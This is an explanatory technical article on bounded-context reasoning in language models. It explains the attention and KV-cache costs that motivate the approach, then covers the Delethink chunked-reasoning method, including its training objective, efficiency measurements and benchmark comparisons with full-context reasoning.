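# Reasoning with constant memory: chunked and windowed chains of thought, their cost in accuracy, and their monitorability

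## Why does thinking longer cost more per token?

Bounded-context reasoning lets a language model think for a very long time while seeing only a fixed amount of its earlier thinking. Researchers have proposed several versions since 2025. Some delete the older reasoning and keep only the latest stretch, some replace it with a summary, and some drop it from view one word at a time. All of them respond to the fact that current models need much more computation to produce the hundred-thousandth word of a line of reasoning than the hundredth. They also change what people can learn by reading a model's reasoning, which is one of the few ways to check how a model arrived at its answer.

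### Tokens, attention and the KV cache

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. It writes one token at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token, picking one and appending it to the text. The tokens it can read at each step are its context, and the context window is the maximum size of that context.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each do two kinds of work. One kind processes each token separately and takes the same amount of computation for each. The other, attention, uses information from earlier tokens to process the current one. Each token has three attention vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. To process token t, the model compares that token's query q with the key of every token up to and including t, converts the comparisons into weights that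 add up to one, and uses them to average the values. The weight on token i is proportional to exp(q·k / √d), where k is token i's key and d is the number of entries in each vector. Each layer does this in several parallel units called heads.

A token can only attend backwards, so its keys and values never change once the model has computed them. The software therefore stores them in the processor's memory, in what is called the KV cache, instead of recomputing them at every step. Above the first layer, a token's cached keys and values also carry information about earlier tokens, which the layers below have mixed in.

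A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought. The thinking length is the total number of reasoning tokens the model writes on one problem. Usually, all of these tokens stay in the context until the answer is finished, which we call full-context reasoning.

Much of this training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer within the thinking budget (the maximum thinking length allowed) and 0 for anything else, without grading the intermediate steps. The model makes eight attempts at each problem. Each attempt gets a score of (R − μ)/σ, where R is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight attempts succeed,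 μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so a success scores roughly +1.7 and a failure −0.6. Training then makes every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely. Each training step covers 128 problems, or 1,024 attempts. With a budget of 24,000 tokens, that is up to about 25 million tokens per step for 1,000 steps, enough for the compute used per token to matter.

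### The arithmetic of full-context reasoning

In full-context reasoning, token t has to read the keys and values of the t − 1 tokens before it. Summed over a chain of T tokens, that is T(T − 1)/2, or about T²/2, reads in every attention head, which is why attention is called quadratic. A chain of 24,000 tokens takes about 288 million reads, and a chain of 48,000 takes about 1.15 billion, four times as many for twice the text. The work in layers that process each token separately only doubles.

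Memory grows more gently, in proportion to T, but it starts from a surprisingly high base. Raschka, who maintains a public gallery of model architectures, gives the standard formula for the cache that one token adds:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. There can be fewer KV heads than query heads because several query heads may share the same keys and values.

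R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model used in many of the experiments on bounded context, is a convenient example. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by training an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model on reasoning text from its much larger R1. Hugging Face's *MiniMath-R1-1.5B / config.json*, the configuration file for a derivative of the model, lists 28 layers, a hidden size of 1,536 split over 12 query heads (128 numbers per head), 2 KV heads and 2 bytes per number. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same layer and head counts for the family from which DeepSeek started. The formula gives 2 × 28 × 2 × 128 = 14,336 numbers, or 28,672 bytes, for every token, compared with a few bytes for a token of plain text.

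The table is calculated from that figure. Its last column divides the memory left on an 80 GB Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, after loading DeepSeek's 3.55 GB of published weights.

| Thinking length | Token-to-token reads per head | KV cache | Full-length chains that fit on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 288 million | 0.69 GB | 111 |
| 96,000 | 4.6 billion | 2.75 GB | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 28.7 GB | 2 |

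The bottom row disagrees with a published claim. In the version of their paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Markovian Thinker*, write that the cache of a million-token chain on this very model "alone fills an entire H100". By the arithmetic it fills a little over a third of one, and filling the card would take about 2.7 million tokens. Real memory use does run above such estimates, as Raschka points out, because of padding and serving buffers, but those would have to more than double the cache to close the gap. The claim would be safe for many other models. Qwen3 8B, a mid-sized open model, adds 147,456 bytes per token by Raschka's count, so a million tokens would need 147 GB, nearly two H100s. (The small model's configuration also stops at 131,072 positions, so the million-token chain is a thought experiment either way.)

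### Why memory turns into time

Even when the cache fits in memory, it slows the model down, because the processor has to fetch all of it for each new token. According to *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025), this fetching dominates the running time. A server can fetch the model's weights once for all the requests it is handling together, but it has to fetch each request's cache separately. Long chains also leave room for fewer requests, and *AbridgeKV* (2026) identifies the cache, rather than the weights, as the limit on how many can run together.

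Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, turn this into a cost model. For one chain of T tokens after a short question it reduces to

cost ≈ 2PT + rDT² + IDT²

where P is the number of parameters, D the quantity of numbers cached per token, and r the number of query heads that share a KV head. I describes the hardware: how much arithmetic the chip can do in the time it takes to fetch a number. The opening term is the work of the ordinary layers, the middle one is the arithmetic of attention, and the last is the fetching. For the small model above, r is 6, and the arithmetic of attention catches up with that of the ordinary layers at around 35,000 tokens. Fetching brings the crossing much further forward, because chips calculate far faster than they fetch. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that once a chain passes 4,096 tokens, attention costs 10 to 1,000 times as much as the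 parameters do.

This makes small models less economical than their size suggests. Qwen3-0.6B occupies 1.2 GB but needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, while a model about fifty times its size needs only 8 GB of cache. On competition mathematics, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that chains longer than 10,000 tokens were worth their cost only for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. With smaller models, the money was better spent on a bigger one.

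The same logic applies to a busy server. Aghajohari and colleagues derive that when requests saturate the processor and chains are long, the number of tokens it produces per second is inversely proportional to chain length. Doubling the chain length therefore quadruples the wait, because the processor has to produce twice as many tokens at half the speed.

### What "linear cost" and "constant memory" mean

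If each token can read at most the question, which is Q tokens long, and C other tokens, then T tokens of reasoning take at most T × (Q + C) reads. This limit grows linearly with T. With C at 8,000 and a short question, 96,000 tokens of reasoning need at most about 770 million reads per head, compared with 4.6 billion for full-context reasoning. For a million tokens, the figures are 8 billion and 500 billion. Constant memory means that the KV cache stops growing once the context reaches its cap. For the small model, the cache stops growing at about 0.23 GB, however long the reasoning continues.

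Both terms describe only growth with thinking length, but the formula also includes the length of the question, Q. If the question contains 100,000 tokens of source code, the cache starts at 2.9 GB, and the model has to read all of that for every token of reasoning. Reasoning problems tend to have short questions and long working, so papers on the subject can usually ignore Q.

A method whose computation grows linearly doesn't use less computation at every length. Aghajohari and colleagues calculate that their own method, with contexts of 8,000 tokens, uses slightly more arithmetic than full-context reasoning up to about 30,000 tokens, because it processes some of its text twice. Only the processor's memory is held constant, so an operator can still save the deleted reasoning to disk as text, which takes up almost no space.

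### Other ways to cut the bill

Developers can also shorten the reasoning, for example by rewarding brief correct solutions or stopping the model early. Halving a chain's length cuts its attention reads to a quarter. But the reads still grow with the square of the length, and a problem that needs 100,000 tokens requires as much computation as before.

A larger engineering effort aims to make attention more efficient while keeping every token. Raschka lists the main methods: fewer KV heads, fewer bytes per number, caches shared by several layers, and compressed keys and values. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts the cache for a million tokens at about 2% of the size a common older design would need. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes that model's successor, which shares caches across layers and stores them at 4 bits per number. Raschka quotes 890 bytes per token for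 the part of the successor's cache that grows, so a million tokens take less than 1 GB, even though the model has hundreds of billions of parameters. By comparison, the small 1.5-billion-parameter model uses three times as much for 96,000 tokens.

Savings on that scale weaken the case for bounding the context at moderate lengths but don't remove it, because the work needed for each further token and the size of the cache both still grow with the length of the text, as Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* points out. Many of these designs attend to a small selected set of earlier tokens, often 2,048 of them. This limits the attention work but doesn't cap memory, because the full history stays there for the model to choose from. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, distinguish bounded from unbounded methods by whether the work per token levels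 off as the chain grows without end or keeps rising, however slowly.

Cache eviction is a borderline case. It keeps a fixed number of cache entries, chosen by how recent they are or how much attention they have received, and discards the rest. Savings per token can be misleading because the model may write more tokens. *AbridgeKV* reports that when simple eviction rules kept a quarter of the cache, 38% to 58% of attempts ran until they hit the 32,000-token limit. With the strongest published method tested, the model wrote 40% to 69% more tokens than the unmodified model, which offset part of the savings per token.

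### Three ways to bound the context

The methods with the most evidence behind them work on the text itself, and they come in three forms.

- **Reset with the last tokens.** The model writes until its context is full, and the software then clears the context and restarts it from the question and the last few thousand tokens, as in Aghajohari and colleagues' method, Delethink.
- **Reset with a summary.** The context fills and clears in the same way, but a summary of the reasoning so far, usually by the model itself, takes the place of the last tokens.
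- **Sliding window.** There is no restart: the oldest reasoning token drops out each time a new one arrives, and in the better versions the question, or prefix, stays in place throughout.

In the two methods with resets, a chunk is the reasoning between one reset and the next, and the carryover is the text that passes from one chunk to the next.

### How researchers compare them

Three benchmarks appear in most comparisons with full-context reasoning. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students with 30 problems a year, each with a whole-number answer. GPQA-Diamond has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming competitions, and a solution counts if it passes a set of tests. Its problems are dated, so evaluators can pick recent ones that are less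 likely to be in a model's training data. Aghajohari and colleagues used those from August 2024 to February 2025.

Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Papers therefore report averages with labels such as avg@64, which means that the model attempted every problem 64 times and the score is the share of attempts that were right, with no voting between them. A score of 30% means that a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time on average, not that the model can solve only 30% of the problems. AIME has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a single run would be nearly useless for telling two methods apart. Aghajohari and colleagues drew 256 responses per problem, which brought the standard deviation of their averages below 0.4 points. Repeated sampling reduces the noise from random attempts but doesn't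 make up for the small number of problems, so a lead of a point or two on one year's AIME is weak evidence about the next year's.

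## How does a model reason in fixed-size chunks?

Delethink, which Aghajohari and colleagues introduced in *The Markovian Thinker*, is the simplest of the bounded-context methods. It needs no summary, second model or change to the network, and their published sample version takes fewer than fifty lines of Python.

### The loop

The method has three parameters: C is the number of reasoning tokens the context can hold, m is the number of tokens carried over at each reset, and I is the maximum number of chunks. In round numbers, the main experiment uses C = 8,000, m = 4,000 and I = 5. With these settings, a long attempt at a problem goes as follows.

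1. The model reads the question and writes up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning. If it finishes its answer within them, the loop ends there, and the attempt is no different from full-context reasoning.
2. Otherwise the software stops the model, mid-sentence if need be, and clears the context. It builds a new context from the question, the first 100 tokens of the reasoning, and the most recent 4,000 (tokens 4,001 to 8,000).
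3. The model continues for up to C − m = 4,000 new tokens, which fills the context again.
4. The software resets again, now carrying over tokens 8,001 to 12,000. The loop repeats until the model ends its answer or uses up its fifth chunk.

Aghajohari and colleagues keep the first 100 tokens of reasoning in every later context, as if they were part of the question, because a model may begin with a plan.

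The first chunk contributes C tokens and each later one C − m, so the longest possible thinking length is

C + (I − 1)(C − m)

Five chunks give 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens. Raising I to 23 gives 8,000 + 22 × 4,000 = 96,000 tokens with the same context and memory. Position numbering also restarts at each reset, so R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is configured for at most 131,072 positions, can generate a million tokens of reasoning without approaching that limit.

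At each reset the software also has to empty the KV cache and compute new keys and values for the 4,000 tokens it keeps. It can't reuse the old ones, because the model computed them with the deleted text in context, and above the first layer they carry information from that text. The processor can re-encode all 4,000 tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one at a time. A sliding window avoids this extra work, but recomputing ensures that the model carries only text across the reset.

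When m is half of C, the carryover from each chunk after the first is exactly the text the model added in that chunk. The model can therefore read an intermediate result only in the chunk where it writes it and in the next one, unless it writes the result out again. To use a result from the end of chunk 1 in chunk 23, the model has to restate it in each of the 21 chunks in between. Restating a single equation takes little space, but a large table of partial results could take up much of every chunk.

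*InftyThink+* (2026), which develops a competing method based on summaries, describes the trade-off in carrying over the raw last tokens. Doing so avoids the errors of a bad summary, needs no extra writing and lets the model resume in the middle of a thought. But repeated cutting gradually loses older information, which a summary could have kept.

### What "Markovian" means

A process is Markov if its past affects its future only through its present state. In noughts and crosses, for example, the marks on the grid determine what can happen next, and the order in which the players made them doesn't matter.

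Full-context reasoning already fits this definition, as Aghajohari and colleagues point out, because the whole text so far counts as the present state. The trouble is that this state keeps growing. In reinforcement learning, the environment is the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. For a language model the action is a new token a, and the usual rule appends it to the text s:

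s′ = s + a

Delethink keeps this rule inside a chunk and replaces it at the boundaries:

s′ = question + last m tokens of s + a

The state then never exceeds the question, the 100 opening tokens and C other tokens. Aghajohari and colleagues use the term "Markovian Thinker" for a model that reasons with a state of constant size.

It is true by construction that deleted text can influence later reasoning only through what the software carries over. This would hold for a hopeless model as well as a good one. Whether the carryover contains enough to go on with is an empirical matter. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, describe the ideal: given the carried text, what the model writes next should be nearly independent of what the software deleted. If π is the model's probability distribution over continuations, that means

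π(continuation | question, carryover) ≈ π(continuation | question, all reasoning so far)

The approximation can be close for the next few hundred tokens and poor after that. Cao and Xie met this problem when they trained a summariser to satisfy the criterion on short continuations. The plain version of their score strongly favoured copying the last tokens of the reasoning, because the most recent text is usually the best guide to the next line. Copying can lose a fact that the model needs 5,000 tokens later, but that fact barely affects the next line, so a score based on short continuations hardly penalises the loss.

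There is some evidence that a compact state helps learning as well as saving computation. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) compares models trained on logical-reasoning tasks with different inputs. Models given the history of both states and actions did substantially better than those given only the actions, and models given only the current state did better still. The paper suggests this is because redundant history introduces misleading correlations. In those experiments, the model had access to the true state of the problem, but a model in the Delethink loop has to write its own state and may leave something out.

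### Counting the work

A full chunk ends with C tokens of reasoning in the context. Each token has attended once to the tokens before it, either when the model wrote it or when the software re-encoded it after a reset. Each attention head therefore performs C²/2 reads per chunk, or 32 million when C is 8,000, and I times as many over a whole attempt. The table leaves out the question and the 100 opening tokens, which add little.

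| Thinking length | Chunks | Reads per head, full context | Reads per head, chunked | Reduction | Tokens the other layers process when chunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 5 | 288 million | 160 million | 1.8 times | 40,000 |
| 96,000 | 23 | 4.6 billion | 736 million | 6.3 times | 184,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 249 | 500 billion | 8.0 billion | 63 times | 1,992,000 |

The last column shows why the overall saving is smaller than the saving in attention. The layers that process each token separately do the same work per token regardless of context length. In the loop, their total work nearly doubles because they process most tokens twice, once when the model writes them and once as carryover.

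Aghajohari and colleagues calculate that at a million tokens Delethink needs 17 times less arithmetic than full-context reasoning, while attention reads fall 63-fold. A rough calculation for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B shows why total arithmetic falls less. Count the work the other layers do over a million tokens with full context as 1 unit. Attention needs as much work as those layers at around 35,000 tokens, so at a million tokens it needs about 29 units, for a total of 30. Chunking cuts attention's work to about half a unit but doubles the other layers' work to 2 units. The new total is about 2.5 units, four-fifths of it in the other layers.

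By this count the saving is 12-fold rather than 17-fold, probably because the 17-fold figure follows a common convention of counting attention between every pair of tokens, including pairs in which a token would have to read later text. This roughly doubles the arithmetic attributed to attention. With that convention, and with all 1.78 billion of the model's stored parameters included, the same calculation gives a saving of about 18-fold.

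The double processing can also make chunking slower than full context for short reasoning. A chunked attempt of T tokens puts an extra T − C tokens through the non-attention layers but saves (T − C)²/2 attention reads in each head. The extra work grows linearly and the saving quadratically, so they balance at the crossover of about 30,000 tokens from the previous section (32,000 in the main text of the paper). Excluding reads that never happen from the count moves the crossover to about 43,000 tokens. It comes later still in wider models, because the work of the non-attention layers grows roughly with the square of the width, while the work of attention grows only in proportion to the width.

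Below that length, chunking is slower only in the parts of the job where arithmetic limits the speed. The speed of generating text depends more on reading the cache from memory, so a smaller cache helps at any length beyond the first chunk.

The choice of m matters as much as the choice of C. For each new token, the other layers process C/(C − m) tokens and each attention head makes C²/(2(C − m)) reads. With C = 8,000 and m = 4,000, the other layers process 2 tokens and each head makes 8,000 reads. Cutting m to 2,000 lowers these to 1.3 tokens and about 5,300 reads, but leaves the model half as much text to resume from. Raising m to 7,000 means each chunk adds only 1,000 new tokens, and the work per new token rises to 8 tokens and 32,000 reads. At this setting, chunked reasoning makes more attention reads than full-context reasoning unless the attempt is longer than about 56,000 tokens. Doubling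 both C and m doubles the reads but doesn't change the number of tokens the other layers process.

### Training a model inside the loop

Some reasoning models can work in this loop without being trained for it, which gives reinforcement learning a good starting point. Others have more difficulty. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) applies Delethink to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, without training it for the loop. The paper notes that a question followed by a fragment of cut-off reasoning is unlike the text such a model was trained on. It also suggests that when a model is stuck on a hard problem, a short piece of its own unsuccessful reasoning often isn't enough to help it make progress.

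Training the model in the loop gives it practice at resuming. Rewards and scores work as in the previous section, and an attempt's score is called its advantage, A. Each attempt gets one reward, and every token in all of its chunks gets the same advantage.

Aghajohari and colleagues derive the method from the probability of a complete attempt τ, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In logarithms,

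log π(τ) = Σₗ Σₜ log π(yₗ,ₜ | xₗ, yₗ,<ₜ)

where xₗ is the context at the start of chunk l, yₗ is the text the model adds in that chunk, yₗ,ₜ is its t-th token and yₗ,<ₜ is the text before that token. The resets don't appear in the sum because they follow a fixed rule that involves neither chance nor the model's weights. To make a successful attempt more likely, training therefore raises the probability of each token in the context where the model wrote it. The full objective, which training maximises, is

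J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_g (1/ℓ(τ_g)) Σₗ U(xₗ, yₗ; θ) ]

U(x, y; θ) = Σₜ min( ρₜA, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂)A ) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the set of weights that training adjusts, and E is an average over questions and over the model's random choices.
- G is the number of attempts at each question, here 8, and τ_g is attempt number g.
- ℓ(τ_g) is the number of tokens the model wrote in that attempt, across all its chunks.
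- U is the contribution of one chunk.
- ρₜ is the probability of token t under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the attempt.
- The clip function holds ρₜ between 1 − ε₁ and 1 + ε₂, here 0.80 and 1.26. Once an update has raised a good token's probability by 26%, or lowered a bad one's by 20%, the objective offers nothing for going further.
- KL measures how far the model π has drifted from a reference model π_ref, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Aghajohari and colleagues set β to 0, so this term disappears.

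Dividing by ℓ gives every attempt the same total weight. Each token's advantage gets half as much weight in a successful 24,000-token attempt as in a 12,000-token one. Without the division, attempts with more chunks would count for more.

Because the chunks share a reward, text near the end of chunk 2 gets credit for a correct answer in chunk 5. If attempts succeed more often when the carryover includes the current equation, the results so far and the approaches that have already failed, training makes the model more likely to write these where they will survive the next reset. Aghajohari and colleagues call this carried-over text a "textual state". The reward doesn't prescribe its format. In the paper's two examples with marked chunk boundaries, the trained model writes ordinary working, with restated equations and frequent uses of "Wait", rather than neat notes.

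At these settings, training may put fairly weak pressure on the model to write a good state. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that 8,000 tokens is nearly 20 textbook pages, so the carryover is about ten pages, and the last ten pages of working will often contain what the model needs even if it makes no special effort to include it. Their evidence that training improves the carried text is also indirect, because they show that accuracy rises but don't compare carryovers from before and after training.

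Cao and Xie object that a reward for the final answer doesn't isolate what the carried text contributed. A model may write an excellent carryover in chunk 2 and then make an arithmetic slip in chunk 4, in which case training makes that carryover less likely. Or it may lose a result, happen to find it again, and still get full credit for the attempt. Such errors tend to average out over many attempts, but the signal gets noisier as chunks accumulate, because a 23-chunk attempt has 22 carryovers and they all receive the same reward of 0 or 1.

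Training also teaches the model to finish in time, since an attempt that uses up its last chunk without an answer gets no reward. Aghajohari and colleagues found that successful attempts grew longer over the course of training, while those that had failed by running too long became shorter. The model can't see which chunk it is in, because chunk 5 starts just as chunk 3 does, with the question, the 100 opening tokens and 4,000 tokens of recent reasoning. It can learn how long an attempt should usually be, or judge its progress from the reasoning it can see, but it can't count how many chunks it has left.

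The comparison with full-context training looks fair. Aghajohari and colleagues tuned the training settings for the full-context model and reused them for Delethink, so any advantage from tuning should go to the full-context model. Both runs start from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and use the same 40,000 competition-level math problems and eight H100s. For the 96,000-token version, they trained the model from the 24,000-token run for another 150 steps on harder problems.

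### Measured speed and memory

The savings that Aghajohari and colleagues report rest on different kinds of evidence. The cache sizes in the table come from the arithmetic in the previous section, and the other figures come from their paper.

| | Full context | Delethink | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training step, 24,000-token budget | 248.5 seconds | 215 seconds | Measured |
| Writing the attempts | 170 seconds | 130 seconds | Measured |
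| Backward pass | 70 seconds | 80 seconds | Measured |
| Tokens per second per H100 | 6,000 | 8,500 | Measured |
| Largest KV cache for one attempt | 0.69 GB | 0.23 GB | Calculated |
| Training at an average of about 96,000 tokens | 27 H100-months | 7 H100-months | Extrapolated from timed steps |
| Arithmetic for 1,000,000 tokens | 17 | 1 | Calculated |

The conference paper's abstract describes the result as "40% faster with 70% less memory footprint". The 40% refers to the rate at which the model writes tokens. The time spent writing falls by 24%, and a whole training step is only 13% shorter. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, offsets part of the gain because it depends mainly on arithmetic, and Delethink needs more arithmetic at these lengths. Over 1,000 steps on eight processors, this saves roughly 75 of 550 H100-hours.

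The attempts were probably too short to gain much more. If the measured rates held throughout the writing phase, the eight processors produced about 8.8 million tokens per step with Delethink and 8.2 million with full context. Divided among 1,024 attempts, that is about 8,600 and 8,000 tokens each, so the average Delethink attempt was barely longer than its first chunk.

The 70% memory saving applies to the KV cache, while the model's weights take up as much memory as before. The saving is close to the two-thirds reduction expected from a cap of 8,000 tokens instead of 24,000.

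Aghajohari and colleagues timed single training steps at a series of target reasoning lengths up to 96,000 tokens. As length increased, the time per step grew quadratically with full context and linearly with Delethink. The model's writing speed fell steadily with full context but stayed constant with Delethink. The figures of 27 and 7 H100-months (one H100 running for a month) are projections from these timings to a complete training run that nobody carried out. Aghajohari and colleagues couldn't afford to train the full-context model with a 96,000-token budget. Their Delethink run with that budget produced reasoning that averaged 36,000 tokens on AIME 2024 and 42,000 on AIME 2025, less than half the average length used in the projections.

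The measurements all come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and an unusually small cache per token, so the ratios will differ for other models. The figure for a million tokens includes only arithmetic. The difference in time could well be larger, because at that length a full-context model spends most of its time fetching its cache.

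## Does chunked reasoning match full-context reasoning on maths, science and code?

Chunked reasoning matches full-context reasoning on most standard benchmarks, provided the chunks are long enough for the model. Some small models score higher with chunked reasoning, mainly because they reason for longer. The evidence for models without special training covers sizes up to 120 billion parameters. The published comparison for models trained with chunked reasoning covers only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

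### Models with no training in the loop

The R1-Distill models were trained without resets. Aghajohari and colleagues ran three sizes in the Delethink loop, with chunks of up to 8,000 tokens, and compared them with ordinary full-context reasoning of up to 32,000 tokens, the maximum that DeepSeek recommends. The table, from the October 2025 version of their paper, gives the full-context score and then the chunked score in each cell, in percent.

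| R1-Distill model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.3 → 37.2 | 23.6 → 29.5 | 33.9 → 34.6 | 19.2 → 19.9 |
| 7B | 54.4 → 64.1 | 40.5 → 47.1 | 50.7 → 50.2 | 37.9 → 39.7 |
| 14B | 68.9 → 71.8 | 52.8 → 52.5 | 55.6 → 57.5 | 51.5 → 52.2 |

The two smaller models gain 6 to 10 points on competition maths. All other differences are within 3 points, which is too small to be reliable here. In the conference version, Aghajohari and colleagues give the 14B model a full-context score of 59.1 on GPQA-Diamond instead of 55.6, while its chunked score stays at 57.5. Chunking therefore trails by 1.6 points instead of leading by 1.9. The 7B model's result on the same benchmark changes the opposite way, with chunking leading in the conference version instead of trailing.

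The large gains in maths come with longer reasoning. The 1.5B model's gain on AIME 2024 comes from extending its chunked reasoning to 128,000 tokens, while the full-context attempts stop at 32,000, although Aghajohari and colleagues describe the compute budgets as equal. A 128,000-token attempt takes 31 chunks. By the previous section's arithmetic, that means about twice as many attention reads as a 32,000-token full-context attempt, and nearly eight times as many tokens through the other layers. But a larger budget wouldn't have closed the gap for the full-context model, because its accuracy stopped rising at around 40,000 tokens when Aghajohari and colleagues ran it with budgets of up to 128,000.

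Forcing a full-context model to continue doesn't help much either. Budget forcing cuts the response where the model tries to finish, adds the word "Wait" and lets it carry on. On AIME 2024 this stretched the 1.5B model's average reasoning from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, and accuracy fell steadily as the number of forced continuations rose. In one failure that Aghajohari and colleagues trace, the model solved a geometry problem correctly in 9,287 tokens and confirmed its answer of 113 when forced to continue. On a later forced continuation it reopened a step it had already settled, and ended with 15. So writing more text doesn't by itself explain the chunked models' gains. It matters whether the model continues because it hasn't finished or is second-guessing an answer it already has.

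Aghajohari and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. The 1.5B model rarely solved three of the problems at ordinary lengths, but solved them much more reliably when it could think for longer in chunks. On many of the other problems, thinking for longer didn't help.

### Larger models

Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking, an open reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, needs bigger chunks. With a context of 16,000 tokens, its accuracy on all four benchmarks nearly matches that of the same model using its full context of up to 256,000 tokens. With a context of 8,000 tokens, it falls behind and gains less from additional thinking.

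GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is the largest model that Aghajohari and colleagues tested. They report that with 16,000-token contexts it "almost matches" its full-context accuracy. When they counted a problem as solved if most of the model's attempts gave the right answer, GPT-OSS solved 161 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond problems in chunks and 159 with full context. On each AIME, it solved one more problem with full context than in chunks.

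A model could lose some abilities and gain others without changing its total score, so Aghajohari and colleagues checked which problems each method solved. For Qwen3, the two methods solved the same 28 problems on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, both solved 26 problems, and each solved one that the other missed. The methods overlapped less on GPQA-Diamond, where both solved 121 problems and each solved another 18 alone. Aghajohari and colleagues report these figures as 77% and about 11%, which are shares of the 157 problems that at least one method solved. Neither method solved the other 41 problems in the benchmark.

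The methods may differ on these 36 problems because chunking helps with some kinds of science question and hurts with others. Or the model may be right about half the time on these problems, so the majority could come out right or wrong by chance. Comparing two separate full-context runs would show how many problems differ by chance alone, but Aghajohari and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

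An attempt that finishes within its first chunk doesn't test the method. GPQA-Diamond responses tend to be much shorter than those on AIME or LiveCodeBench, so a match there is less informative about forgetting than the benchmark's difficulty might suggest.

### How much text has to survive a reset?

Aghajohari and colleagues varied the context size C and the carryover m separately.

To test the carryover, they fixed C at 8,000 tokens and varied m from 1,000 to 7,000 in steps of 1,000. As m grew, they raised the maximum number of chunks from 6 to 37 to keep the thinking budget at about 44,000 tokens. The R1-Distill models scored about the same at every setting, so carrying over 1,000 tokens (two to three textbook pages, by the paper's conversion) worked about as well as carrying over 7,000.

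This suggests that the standard choice of m = 4,000 is larger than these models need. A full-length attempt processes about 80,000 tokens in the non-attention layers when m is 4,000, compared with 48,000 when m is 1,000. However, all the training runs kept m at half of C, so it is unclear whether a smaller m would also be enough with training.

Qwen3 behaved differently, with accuracy on both AIMEs and on LiveCodeBench rising clearly as the carryover grew. Immediately after a reset, the model has only m tokens of recent reasoning to work from, and Qwen3 evidently needs more than R1-Distill does. Aghajohari and colleagues think this is likely because Qwen3 was trained with much longer contexts (256,000 tokens compared with 32,000) and writes longer solutions on these benchmarks. When C was only 4,000, the R1-Distill models also did better with larger carryovers, the 7B model on most tasks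 and the 1.5B model on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond.

For the context size, they compared 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, with m at half of C each time. The best size depended on the model:

- The 1.5B model did better with 4,000 than with 8,000 on both AIMEs and LiveCodeBench, though it fell behind on GPQA-Diamond.
- For the 7B and 14B models, 8,000 was usually best or tied for best.
- With 2,000, all three models rarely came near their full-context scores. The exception was the 1.5B model on AIME, which caught up at very large thinking budgets.

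With a 2,000-token context, the models almost never finish. They keep writing until the budget runs out, and their responses are much longer than with larger contexts. Each new chunk starts with only 1,000 tokens of recent work and with position numbers reset to the beginning. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that both push the model to continue when it should conclude.

### After training in the loop

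The previous section compared the speed of the two main training runs, one in the loop and one with full context. Each had a budget of 24,000 tokens and ran for 1,000 steps on maths problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. Aghajohari and colleagues also trained a third copy of the model with full context and a budget of only 8,000 tokens.

The chunked model and the 24,000-token full-context model performed equally well at the start of training, and the chunked model matched or slightly outperformed the other at equal numbers of steps. Aghajohari and colleagues then compared the checkpoint from each run that scored best on AIME 2024. The chunked model scored higher on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament of 2025, though the AIME 2024 result is the weakest evidence of the three because they had used that test to select the checkpoints. On GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench,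 which differ from the training problems, training helped only modestly, and the chunked model matched or slightly beat the full-context one.

The full-context model with the 8,000-token budget ended 5.5 points below the chunked model. This gap rules out the possibility that the chunked model does all its useful work in the last chunk, as an 8,000-token reasoner that gets several tries. In that case, the extra 16,000 tokens should have added little.

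The reason the chunked model beats the full-context one is less clear. Aghajohari and colleagues hypothesize that models reason better in short contexts because most of their pretraining text was short. The lead is small, and each curve apparently comes from a single training run, so it is safer to conclude that the two methods perform equally well.

They also trained versions with smaller contexts and the same 24,000-token budget. With a context of 4,000 tokens, a full-length attempt has 10 resets, and the model did almost as well as with 8,000. With a context of 2,000, there are 22 resets and a carryover of 1,000 tokens. That model started far lower and stayed behind, but it ended with higher accuracy than the original model had before this training. Training can therefore make up for some of the damage from very short contexts. It is unclear from these runs how much of the recovery comes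 from writing better carryovers, because ordinary full-context training on the same problems also raises accuracy.

The 96,000-token version, trained further from the 24,000-token chunked model, reached 49% on AIME 2024. It matched or beat the earlier model even when that model had 128,000 tokens at test time. But it also had more training, on harder problems, so longer thinking may not be the only cause of the improvement. There is also no full-context model with the same budget to compare it with.

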